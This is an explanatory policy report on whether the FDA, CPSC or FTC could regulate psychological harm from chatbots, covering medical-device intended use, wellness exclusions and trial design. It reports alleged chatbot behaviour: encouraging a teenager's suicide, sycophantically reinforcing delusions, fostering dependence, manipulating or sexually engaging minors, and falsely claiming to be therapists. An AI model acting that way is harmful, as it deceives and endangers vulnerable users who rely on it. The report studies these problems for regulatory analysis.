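# Which existing product safety regulators could cover psychological harm from chatbots

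## Psychological harm from chatbots and what a safety regulator does

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write each reply. People use chatbots to draft letters and fix code, and also to talk about loneliness, grief and thoughts of suicide. Families, psychologists and US state attorneys general now allege that some chatbots cause psychological harm. The term covers damage to a person's mental state or functioning, from distress to a diagnosable disorder, including self-harm that results from it.

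Legislatures created product safety regulators to deal with poisonous medicines, toys that choke children and sellers who lie, not with psychological harm. Three bodies of law might still cover chatbots. Medical-device law governs products that their makers intend for diagnosing or treating disease. Consumer product safety law deals with household goods that injure people, and consumer protection law deals with companies that mislead customers or treat them unfairly. Which of them applies depends heavily on what kind of product a chatbot is, which is hard to settle.

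### Three kinds of chatbot

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are conversational AI systems that companies sell for many tasks. Companion chatbots are designed or marketed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, and often have imaginary names and personalities (The Washington Times, 2025). Examples include Replika and Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters. A therapy chatbot is one whose maker says it treats or diagnoses a mental disorder.

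Many wellness apps offer help with stress or low mood, but their makers avoid medical claims, which are statements that a product diagnoses, treats, mitigates, cures or prevents a disease or condition. Most mental health apps on sale are of this type, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not reviewed them, according to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers. In the paper, the FDA acknowledged that users may not know the difference between a wellness app and a medical device.

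These labels describe how a company sells a product, but users do not keep to them. Suppose a woman uses ChatGPT for a spreadsheet in the morning. In the evening she tells it about her divorce, as she has every evening for a month, and before bed she asks whether her symptoms sound like depression and which exercises might help. In one day she has used the same software as an assistant, a companion and a therapist, while its maker still sells it as a general-purpose chatbot.

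Emotional support was among the most common uses of generative AI chatbots in 2025, according to the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). The association grouped ChatGPT with Character.AI as unregulated products that people use for companionship, though their makers claim no mental health purpose. People also come to use companion products for therapy. Character.AI users confided in "therapist" characters, and *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reported that a consumer group was worried about where those chats might end up.

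In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sent orders to Alphabet, OpenAI and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, asking how they evaluated the safety of their chatbots "when acting as companions". The title of the FTC's resolution, which PPC Land (2025) printed, refers to companies that offer "Generative AI Companion Products or Services", with no exception for firms that sell a general assistant. The agency grouped general assistants with companion apps by what they do for users. An agency whose law starts from the maker's purpose has much less freedom to do that, and the American Psychological Association urged policymakers to address this gap between stated intent and actual use. The hardest case for every regulator is a chatbot that people rely on for emotional support although its maker claims no medical purpose.

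### The alleged harms

The accusations come mainly from lawsuits, officials' letters and professional warnings. How well studies bear them out is a separate matter.

The gravest harm is encouragement of suicide or self-harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI over his death. They claim that ChatGPT drew him into a harmful psychological dependence and gave him explicit instructions and encouragement for his suicide, according to Lennett's summary of the suit in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (2025). In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Character Technologies and other companies about this and other deaths, including the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). A chatbot may produce text that urges a person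 on, or it may keep chatting when a competent listener would have recognized a crisis and sent for help.

The way chatbots reinforce delusions is fairly well understood. Developers train models partly on human judgments of their replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. This leads to sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) described sycophantic output as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. For example, a man who believes that his neighbors are spying on him might tell a chatbot so. If the reply accepts the premise and adds a plausible detail, he may come back the next night with more. A therapist would both support and challenge him. The American Psychological Association warned that a sycophantic chatbot could instead lock a person into a cycle that worsens the illness. Some people call the outcome "AI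 psychosis", a popular label rather than a diagnosis. The December letter, as quoted by Gizmodo, asked companies to curb "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The deaths it listed include a murder-suicide in Connecticut in which a 56-year-old man and his 83-year-old mother died.

Dependence is less dramatic and probably harder to identify, because it can look like enthusiasm from the outside. The psychologists' advisory lists some signs: a person prefers the chatbot to human relationships, conceals the use, or spends so long on it that work and daily life suffer. Withdrawal from other people may follow. The association attributed part of the problem to design. Personal avatars, warm replies, flattery and memory of past conversations all strengthen the impression of a relationship. The association also compared the pull of these systems to that of endless social media feeds.

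Users who become attached to a chatbot can also be harmed when it changes or disappears. A company runs its chatbot on its own servers and can change the model, remove a feature or close the service without asking anyone. A user who has talked to the same character every day for a year may grieve if it is altered or removed overnight. Character.AI shows how little control users have. Its owner announced bankruptcy in October 2026, and in November Rijo reported a warning from the Consumer Federation of America that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit users' chats. The company said in early December that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. Accounts of users under 18 would not pass to the buyer.

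The remaining accusation is sexual or manipulative talk with minors. 404 Media reported that 44 attorneys general warned AI companies in a 2025 open letter that they would be held accountable for harm to children. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, spoke of "sexually inappropriate conversations with children". Manipulation includes a character pleading with a teenager not to log off, or disparaging the teenager's friends. Many people would call a sexual conversation between a commercial product and a 13-year-old wrong even if the child never showed any symptoms, and a law that covers only injuries will be hard to apply to that kind of complaint.

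### Hazard, risk and the moment of sale

Safety regulators distinguish between hazard and risk. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021), a glossary from the UK's product safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety & Standards, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". Risk depends on both the level of the hazard and how likely it is to cause harm.

A light-up toy with a button battery makes the difference plain. The battery is the hazard, since a child who swallows one can suffer fatal internal burns. If a screw holds the battery compartment shut, the hazard is exactly as bad as before and the risk is far lower. To estimate it, British officials write out a harm scenario, a short chain of events that leads from the hazard to the injury. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* (2024) sets out how. For the toy, the probability of harm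 is the product of three others:

P(harm) = P(compartment opens) × P(child swallows the battery, once it is open) × P(serious injury, once swallowed)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 1 in 50, 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 gives a probability of 1 in 2,000. The assessor then combines that probability with the severity of the injury to determine the level of risk. Under PRISM, a milder harm can rank as a higher risk than a more severe one if it is much more likely, so assessors who find less than a serious risk in the worst case must also consider less severe cases. For a chatbot, mild dependence across millions of users might rank as high a risk as a very rare death.

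One can write the same kind of chain for a chatbot. The model tends to agree with its user, a person with paranoid beliefs talks to it for hours, and the beliefs grow stronger. But every link is harder to measure than a loose screw, because the same message can get different replies on different days and the harm depends on who is reading.

Official methods also give assessors little help with psychological harm. The common hazards listed in PRISM range from sharp edges and hot surfaces to bacteria and smoke alarms that fail to sound. Psychological harm gets a page at the end, where every example begins with a physical event or a near miss, such as escaping a burning house or seeing a child choke. Assessors note such harm when they evaluate a risk, but they do not normally build the scenario around it. The Office for Product Safety & Standards does include mental harm in its general definition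 of harm, so the obstacle here is the assessment method more than the definition.

Regulators can act on a risk before or after a product goes on sale, and with toys they do both. Before sale, a toy must meet a mandatory US safety standard, although officials do not approve each toy individually. After sale, the regulator can have dangerous toys recalled. *ABC Trading Recalls Light-Up Children's Toys*, a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), concerns toys that violated the standard and put children at risk of swallowing a battery. To get a refund, buyers had to email a photograph of the toy in the trash.

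Premarket review goes further than a standard because the maker must submit evidence for a regulator to examine before the product may be sold. The FDA requires this review for many medical devices. It also relies on postmarket monitoring, which means collecting reports and data on a product after it goes on sale. Manufacturers must report certain adverse events, and patients and clinicians may report them voluntarily.

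Neither testing before launch nor correction afterward suits chatbots well. A toy stays the same after it passes a laboratory test, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot at any time, so evidence from before the launch goes out of date. Correcting a fault after launch should be easier than recalling a toy, because the company can change the software for every user at once without anyone returning a product. The Pennsylvania Attorney General reported that the 42 attorneys general asked for recall procedures, safety testing and clear warnings. But unlike a toaster recall, withdrawing a chatbot may distress the people who depend on it most.

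### Three triggers and four questions

Three US federal agencies are the main candidates to act. The FDA oversees medical devices as well as food and drugs. Congress created the CPSC in 1972 to protect people from "unreasonable risks" of injury or death from consumer products, which range from coffee makers to lawn mowers, according to the CPSC's *Who We Are*. The agency is small, and reports having about 520 staff. The FTC polices competition and protects consumers across much of the economy.

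A different fact triggers each agency's involvement. The FDA looks at intended use, the purpose the maker objectively intends for the product. The CPSC looks at injury, and the FTC looks at conduct, including what a company tells its customers and how it treats them. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot talks a man in despair out of phoning his doctor. The FDA would ask what the company meant the product to be for, the CPSC would ask whether a consumer product had injured him, and the FTC would examine the company's advertising and internal safety tests. Regulators abroad use versions of the same triggers, sometimes under other names. EU medical-device law, for example, uses the term "intended purpose".

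Getting through the door is only the start. Four questions decide what any of these regulators could do about a chatbot:

1. Does its law cover the product? An agency without jurisdiction cannot act on even the strongest evidence of harm.
2. What counts as a hazard? The CPSC has described its work as protection from fire, electrical, chemical and mechanical hazards. A persuasive paragraph is none of these.
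3. Who must prove what? Under premarket review the maker carries the burden, and a gap in the evidence keeps the product off the market. When an agency acts after sale, the burden is usually the agency's, and the same gap leaves the product where it is.
4. What can the regulator then order? The CPSC can set mandatory standards, ban products and obtain recalls. The FTC's orders of September 2025 were far milder. They obliged seven companies to file reports within 45 days, under a power for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.

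## How the FDA decides whether a chatbot is a medical device

The FDA can apply its device rules to a chatbot only if the chatbot meets the definition of a "device" in section 201(h)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That definition depends on what the maker intends, so lawyers look for evidence of intended use. They then check whether Congress has excluded that sort of software. Even if the chatbot is a device, its maker may never hear from the FDA, because the agency leaves many low-risk devices alone as a matter of policy.

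### The device definition

The definition of a device that the FDA gave its outside advisers in November 2025 begins with an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance" or similar article. These words fit physical tools better than language models, but the agency has long regulated software under them, as it explained in its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

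Such an article can qualify as a device in three ways. The first, recognition in an official compendium of medicines, is irrelevant to chatbots. The other two depend on the article's intended purpose. The second covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The third covers articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", as long as they do not work mainly through chemical action or by being metabolized. Chatbots easily meet that condition, which excludes drugs.

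A therapy chatbot whose maker says it treats depression falls under the disease part of the device definition. The body-function part could cover many more chatbots, because it isn't limited to disease. Sleep is a function of the body, and a company that sells a chatbot to help people fall asleep intends to affect it. It is less clear whether a chatbot sold to relieve loneliness would count. Mood depends on the brain, which is part of the body, but by that reasoning novels and football matches also affect a function of the body, and novels aren't regulated as devices.

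Both parts of the definition require that the maker intend the effect. A chatbot that worsens a user's paranoia until he needs hospital care has affected how his brain works, but its maker did not intend this. Such harm may well draw the FDA's attention to a product, but it cannot make the product a device.

### What counts as evidence of intended use

21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. "Objective" means that officials go by the evidence, whatever the maker privately had in mind or later says. They may consider the maker's expressions, such as labels, advertisements and spoken statements, as well as the product's design or composition and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it.

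The FDA adopted this wording in 2021, ending a six-year process (FDA Law Blog, *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*). One commenter had argued that only promotional claims made in the marketplace should count. In the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021), the FDA replied that nothing in the Act requires so narrow a view. It quoted four dissenting Supreme Court justices, who wrote in a 2000 tobacco case that the Act "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'". The majority in that case declined to decide the point, and the FDA's legal support comes mostly from lower courts.

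Many of the lower-court cases concern sellers whose labels misstated or left out what the product was for. Some vendors sold cocaine substitutes as "incense" marked "not for drug use". Others sold unlabeled balloons of laughing gas in the parking lot at a rock concert. The court in that case thought the missing labels might strengthen the government's case, since buyers could tell from the setting what the balloons were for. The FDA also described a man who imported dextromethorphan, a cough medicine ingredient, and sold it for recreational use. Five customers died in the four months that his company operated. The agency argued that if only advertising counted, sellers like these could escape regulation by keeping quiet or by printing a false disclaimer.

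Evidence of intended use can also come from inside a company. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021), a note on consumer products by the law firm Sidley, listed directions to the sales force, internal documents and claims that the company never made public.

These precedents apply only partly to chatbots. Laughing gas affects everyone who inhales it in much the same way, so a seller can hardly deny knowing what it is for. The FDA accepted that a seller's claims matter more for a product such as honey, which has no therapeutic effect of its own. In 1963 a court treated honey as a drug because the seller had promoted it as a panacea. A chatbot is somewhere between the two, since its effect varies with the user and the conversation, and most conversations have no medical purpose.

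Makers of general-purpose chatbots know that people talk to the chatbots about their troubles. Under the regulation, officials may infer that a maker intends a product for a particular use if it knows that people use the product that way, even if it doesn't label or advertise the product for that use. They may not rely on that knowledge alone if the FDA has already authorized the product as a device, or exempted it from premarket notification, and health care providers are using it in a new way. Even then, officials may consider the knowledge along with other evidence, as Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device* (2021) pointed out.

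That safeguard does not cover a general-purpose chatbot, because the FDA has not authorized it as a device and the people confiding in it are members of the public. The regulation therefore leaves open whether a company's knowledge of how people use its chatbot could be enough to make it a device. A case based on that knowledge alone would be weak, though. In a 1984 decision about a "radiation detector", the court relied on testimony that people had used it to treat patients, but also on the defendant's training program and financial arrangements. Similar evidence for a chatbot might be an internal memo about users who have replaced their therapist with it, or a feature the company built for those users.

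### The healthy-lifestyle exclusion

In December 2016 Congress narrowed the device definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. Section 520(o)(1)(B) now excludes software "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", provided it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. An app that encourages evening walks is excluded unless its maker claims that the walks will treat depression.

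The exclusion applies to each software function separately, and the FDA accepts that one product may combine device and non-device functions. These are easy to separate in an app with a menu, where the step counter is one function and the heart monitor is another. A chatbot has a single text box, where people type about both recipes and panic attacks. Talking about panic attacks might be a separate function, or one of many things that a single general function can produce. The distinction matters because only a function that its maker intends for a medical purpose can be a device.

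The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document dated January 6, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion and adds a separate policy. The guidance is not binding on the public or the FDA. Under FDA policy, a general wellness product is a low-risk product that its maker intends only to support general health or a healthy lifestyle.

Whether the FDA treats a chatbot as a medical device depends largely on how the company advertises it. If a company advertises that a chatbot that leads people through breathing exercises helps them "manage stress", it is making a permitted claim about general health. Permitted claims can also cover sleep, mental acuity and self-esteem.

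If the company names a chronic condition, it may say that a healthy lifestyle choice "may help to reduce the risk of" the condition or "may help living well with" it, but only where medical opinion generally accepts the connection. The FDA's examples include software that records sleep, work and exercise routines, which "may help living well with anxiety", and software that coaches breathing and relaxation for people with migraines. A claim that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder is a medical claim and takes the product outside the wellness policy, even if the software is the same.

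Companion chatbots don't fit this scheme well, because the listed subjects include neither companionship nor loneliness. A maker would also struggle to use the wording about living well with a condition. The maker would have to show general agreement that talking to software is a healthy lifestyle choice for people with, say, depression, while the American Psychological Association is warning about dependence.

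### Three questions about risk

A general wellness product must also be low risk. Under the guidance, the maker rules a product out if it is invasive, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology that may endanger people "if specific regulatory controls are not applied".

A chatbot does not pierce the skin and is not implanted, so the remaining question is whether it needs specific controls to be safe. The FDA mentions lasers and radiation exposure as risks of this kind. Its examples of products that fail are sunlamps, which can cause skin cancer; implants, which can rupture; skin lasers; a fitness product that draws blood; and a neurostimulation product sold to improve memory. Every risk it describes is physical. Even for the memory product, the FDA cites the electrical stimulation and does not mention the user's mood or thinking.

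However, the list is only illustrative, and suicide is a safety risk in the ordinary sense. The FDA also recommends that makers consider whether it already regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders. A chatbot that takes users through cognitive behavioral exercises resembles those products, although its maker could answer that those products are for people with a diagnosis and typically require a prescription. The FDA could find under the existing guidance that an emotionally supportive chatbot is not low risk, but a maker who read the examples would have little reason to expect that finding.

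### Whether naming a disease is enough

Under the guidance, a product is not a general wellness product if its "labeling, advertising, user interface, or functionality" includes, among other things, references to specific diseases or treatment guidance meant to direct medical management. Any capable chatbot will name diseases and discuss treatments when a user asks. If this exclusion applies to chatbots, almost none of them could qualify under the wellness policy, however they were advertised.

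The paragraph's unqualified reference to "products" supports that reading. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a bulletin from the law firm AGG, took a similar view and warned that features suggesting disease references can bring oversight even to lower-risk software.

However, the FDA's paragraph probably applies only to sensor products, although it doesn't say so explicitly. It appears in a passage about non-invasive sensors, such as wristbands that estimate blood pressure, between a discussion of measured values and one of notifications about readings outside the normal range. Applying it to every product would also contradict the FDA's own examples, because software that "may help living well with anxiety" refers to a specific condition and still qualifies as a general wellness product. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) described the additions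 as concerning wearables and noted that the FDA had not specifically addressed AI-enabled products.

### Exclusion and enforcement discretion

The FDA's device rules do not apply to a software function that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device. Enforcement discretion is different: the rules may legally apply to a product, but the regulator has announced that it will not enforce them. The Congressional Research Service draws this distinction in describing the FDA's wellness policy. The law excludes low-risk software that supports a healthy lifestyle without any link to disease. Low-risk software that links a healthy lifestyle to a chronic condition gets enforcement discretion. An app that helps users "manage stress" is therefore not a device, while one that "may help living well with anxiety" may be a device for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules.

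The FDA does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to determine whether they are devices. It has also told its advisers that it does not enforce device requirements against apps that give patients with a psychiatric diagnosis a coping "skill of the day" to open when their anxiety rises, or against software that offers motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction. Its stated reason is that the risk is low. It is far from obvious that this would be true of a chatbot that makes up a new coping technique in each conversation.

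| Legal position | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not meet the definition | A chatbot sold for drafting letters | Evidence that the maker has a medical purpose |
| Excluded by Congress | Software that plays music to "soothe and relax" | New legislation, or a new purpose |
| Device under enforcement discretion | A coping "skill of the day" for diagnosed patients | A change in FDA policy |
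| Device under active oversight | Computerized behavioral therapy for a psychiatric disorder | The maker dropping the medical purpose |

The FDA can end enforcement discretion by changing its own policy, but only Congress can repeal a statutory exclusion. Neither enforcement discretion nor an exclusion means that a product has been shown to be safe or effective. If a chatbot is a device, the CPSC generally cannot regulate it as a consumer product.

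A product can fall outside the wellness guidance without being a device. A spreadsheet program does, because nobody sells spreadsheets to improve health. A companion chatbot sold purely for friendship may fall outside the guidance for the same reason. Its maker would then lose only the protection of the FDA's policy. To regulate the chatbot, the agency would still have to show under section 201(h)(1) that the product is intended to deal with disease or affect a function of the body. The FDA acknowledged in its paper for the advisers that some software does not meet the definition of a device, whether or not Congress excluded it.

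### Why the decision-support exclusion does not help

Section 520(o)(1)(E) also excludes from the device definition some clinical decision support software, which helps with decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The exclusion applies only to software that supports or provides recommendations to health care professionals, so it does not cover a chatbot that gives medical advice directly to patients. The professional must be able to review the basis for the recommendations and not rely primarily on the software. The software must also work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published clinical guidelines, and must not analyze medical images or certain signals from tests and sensors. The FDA reissued its guidance on clinical decision support software on January 29, 2026.

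A text chatbot might meet the conditions about images and information, but it does not meet all the conditions when the person asking is the patient. A psychiatrist can check the reasoning behind a suggested change of medication against their training and the patient's history, but a patient asking whether to stop taking antidepressants has no such check. The FDA states that software functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device".

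In context, that sentence concerns software whose maker intends it to give recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Whether ChatGPT is a device therefore still depends on its intended use, even though the sentence taken alone would seem to make it one. The FDA also wrote that its existing policies, including the one on wellness products, continue to apply to software for patients. Still, the sentence means that a company marketing a chatbot to the public as a source of health advice could not defend itself by saying that doctors use similar software without FDA review.

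### The dispute over outputs, design and foreseeable use

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their health records and ask about test results. OpenAI stated in its announcement that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), published by Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argued that this disclaimer should not settle the product's intended use. They wrote that officials may consider any relevant source of intent, and that people will predictably ask about a lingering cough to avoid paying for a doctor. If OpenAI has not built guardrails to stop them, the omission is a design feature. On this view, the product's intended use includes diagnosis.

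Martin and Peile's argument is weakest where it treats failing to prevent a use as intending it. A design that only permits a use is weaker evidence of intent than one that serves that use. Their case against ChatGPT Health is stronger because the product takes in medical records and tailors its answers to them. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, and weaker still for a companion app with no medical features.

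Intended use is hard to apply as a test when people use chatbots in ways their makers did not intend. In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) drew on research into everyday use of chatbots for emotional support and urged the agency to adapt its approach to products that work through open-ended conversation. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

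If a salesman said that, it would be good evidence of intended use, because the regulation covers statements by a company's representatives. The precedents about incense and laughing gas leave unresolved whether a chatbot's reply is a statement by its maker. A company could be held responsible for everything its product tells a customer, although nobody at the company wrote the reply and the user may have asked the chatbot to play a therapist. If the company learned of such replies and did nothing, it would find it harder to deny that intended use, because officials could point to both its knowledge and its design choices.

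The opposing view is that whether a chatbot is a medical device depends on how its maker markets it. *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* (Reason magazine, 2025) applies this view to wellness chatbots such as Ash, whose developer, Slingshot AI, told the FDA that its aim was "general wellness by making mental health support more accessible". The article contrasts these chatbots with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps that their makers market as treatments and that the FDA regulates as devices. It also argues that regulation would impose costs, including an annual registration fee of $11,423, and put cheap support out of reach during a shortage of mental health professionals.

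Some of the article's evidence weakens its conclusion. It reported that Therabot, another mental health chatbot, reduced depressive symptoms by 51 percent. That is a reason to make such a product available, but a measurable effect on depression also makes it seem less like honey, because the FDA has counted a product's known effects as evidence of intended use. The figures for Ash fit a wellness purpose better, since they concern loneliness, social support and hope.

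Companies objected to the FDA's broad approach long before chatbots. The law firm Skadden (2021) summarized their complaint that the agency overreaches and fails to distinguish promotional speech from other speech. Some commenters on the 2021 rule argued that it violated the First Amendment. Another commenter proposed that the FDA address concealed uses after sale by collecting information about the risks and perhaps describing them in labeling. The agency refused, explaining in the Federal Register that Congress had required premarket review partly because action after the fact does not stop people from being harmed in the first place.

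In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* asked the agency not to use the word "device" for tools that do not meet the statutory definition. Martin and Peile could agree to that, but they disagree with industry about what evidence shows that a tool meets the definition.

The FDA's recent conduct has favored industry more than its 2021 rule did. In 2025 it took the position that a product that estimates blood pressure is inherently a medical device, because blood pressure is so closely tied to hypertension. It sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a wearable tracker, and the letter confused the industry, according to Foley's *Digital Health Policy*. The FDA abandoned that position in its January 2026 guidance. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explained that no bodily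 measurement now automatically makes a product a medical device, and that the analysis depends on intended use, claims and risk. The agency has thus stopped inferring a medical purpose from a blood pressure reading alone, and a chatbot's ability to discuss depression is a weaker sign of such a purpose.

### What FDA officials have said about general-purpose chatbots

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said on the day the wellness guidance came out that the agency was "not going to outrun that lion" when it came to products that only provide information. He counted ChatGPT and Google among them, according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He added that the agency would not shut such a product down over one inaccurate result, but had to guard against "major safety concerns".

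Critics reply that a chatbot does more than provide information. Martin and Peile argued that, unlike older websites such as WebMD, ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to the user's own records, which makes the answers look like reliable applications of medical knowledge. Makary's remark is also in tension with the agency's own view of software that makes recommendations to patients. A television interview does not change the law, and a later commissioner could take a different position. For now, companies can infer from the remark roughly where the FDA's priorities lie.

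The FDA's written statements are more cautious. In November 2025 it said generative AI products range from software outside its authority to devices at the center of its oversight, and that the large models underlying them may not themselves be medical devices. It says it focuses on devices that could endanger a patient if they fail to function as intended. That focus fits an app that miscalculates a dose better than it fits sycophancy, because a chatbot that flatters a deluded user may be working much as its training led it to. According to Mondaq, experts at the November meeting asked for a clearer framework to separate medical devices from wellness products.

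On August 18, 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper did not change policy or address whether its ideas fall within the agency's existing legal authority. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counted 26 questions for the public in the paper, in categories such as risk, premarket evaluation and monitoring after sale.

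The proposed risk framework has two scales. One runs from software that only informs to software that acts on its own, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong answer. The framework applies only to products that count as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticized the FDA for giving no guidance on which functions make a product a device. The agency acknowledged only that "some or all" of the uses now spreading through health care may fall outside the focus of its oversight.

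Commercial chatbots are not currently under the FDA's purview, MedTech Dive reported in its article on the paper. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told the publication that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers market them for health. Under the current definition of a device, the FDA could oversee chatbots that aren't marketed for health only if other evidence showed a medical purpose. The health department did not say explicitly whether the agency was working on a policy for generative AI in mental health. The FDA's device center has guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices on its list for the current fiscal year, but that guidance will mainly help companies that already accept that their product is a device.

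## What the FDA asks of a chatbot that claims to treat mental illness

A company that advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression establishes an intended use that makes the chatbot a medical device. The company will generally need the FDA's authorization before selling it.

The FDA applies one legal standard to all the devices it reviews: "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Both terms are defined in 21 CFR 860.7. A device is safe enough if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended and with adequate warnings. It is effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is for. Because both tests depend on the intended use, the same software could pass as a treatment for mild insomnia but fail as one for severe depression.

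### Classes and review routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by how much regulatory control they need. Makers of Class I devices, which carry the least risk, must follow general controls such as registering with the agency, running a quality system and reporting certain adverse events. Most Class I devices don't need premarket review. Class II devices are also subject to special controls, which the FDA writes for a specific type of device. Class III devices carry the highest risk.

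There are three main routes through review:

- **510(k) notification.** The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market, in its intended use and technology. Most Class II devices take this route.
- **De Novo request.** This is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, later makers can use the product as their own predicate.
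- **Premarket approval.** The maker of a high-risk device must prove safety and effectiveness independently, without relying on an earlier product.

The FDA already has a device type for therapy apps, called computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders, and a chatbot maker would want to use one of these apps as a predicate. But the FDA told its advisers that the apps supplement a patient's usual care under a clinician's supervision, so a chatbot that replaces a therapist has a different intended use. It also writes new text for every user and can make things up, which an app with prewritten exercises cannot. The first therapy chatbot built on a language model will therefore probably need a De Novo request. Competitors could then cite that chatbot as a predicate in their own 510(k) submissions, so the evidence the FDA accepts from the first applicant will matter to all of them.

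The special controls for existing therapy apps give some idea of what that applicant would face. Pamela Scott, an FDA official, listed software validation, hazard analysis, labeling and well-controlled clinical trials, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the minutes of a November 6, 2025 meeting. A maker must also decide whether to require a prescription, as most authorized mental health devices do. To sell over the counter, the maker must show that people can use the product safely and effectively without a prescriber.

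### What the FDA has authorized

By November 2025 the FDA had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, for conditions including insomnia, depression, anxiety and opioid use disorder. The agency wrote in its briefing paper that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices it had authorized was for mental health.

That statement does not fit the rest of the paper. The FDA defined mental illness there to include autism, and its list of authorized mental health devices includes aids for diagnosing autism in children. These aids analyze patient data and give clinicians a statistical estimate. The agency authorized the first of them, made by Cognoa, in 2021 and announced that the software used a machine learning algorithm. The FDA regulates autism aids as neurological devices, but this does not separate them from mental health devices, because it files computerized behavioral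 therapy under the same part of its regulations.

Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device center, made the narrower and more defensible claim at the meeting that none of the authorized devices used generative AI, which produces new text or images, for mental health conditions. The total number of AI-enabled devices has since grown to about 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

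Reports differ on whether the FDA has authorized any generative AI device. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used the technology "in a regulated way". But Innolitics, a consulting firm for device makers, wrote in its blog post *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA cleared a product called UpDoc by 510(k) in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to hold the conversation, while its decisions follow a fixed protocol, which may explain the disagreement. Neither account describes a chatbot that treats mental illness.

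### Why the FDA wants a sham chatbot

People with depression often improve during a trial whatever treatment they get. Some would have recovered anyway, and others feel better because they expect to or because someone is paying attention to them. The FDA said it usually expects randomized controlled trials in mental health because of this high placebo response. These trials assign people to the treatment or the comparison by chance.

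In trials of software, the FDA looks for a sham or active control, which serves the same purpose as a sugar pill in a drug trial. The control is a second program that is the same as the first except for the therapeutic element. Participants should spend about as long on either program, find both equally easy to use, and be unable to guess which one they have. If both groups improve equally, the therapeutic element gave no additional benefit.

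A sham is harder to build for a chatbot than for an app with exercises. If researchers give the control group a chatbot that converses warmly but offers no cognitive behavioral therapy, which works on habits of thought and behavior, the warm conversation may relieve depression by itself. The sham would then also be a treatment, and the trial would understate the product's effect. If they make the sham cold or dull, participants will guess what it is and leave. The developer has to decide in advance which part of the conversation is supposed to treat the illness, but a language model does not neatly separate that part from the rest.

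The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot avoided the problem by not using a sham. Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College built the chatbot, Therabot, and published their results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waitlist, with access only after the study.

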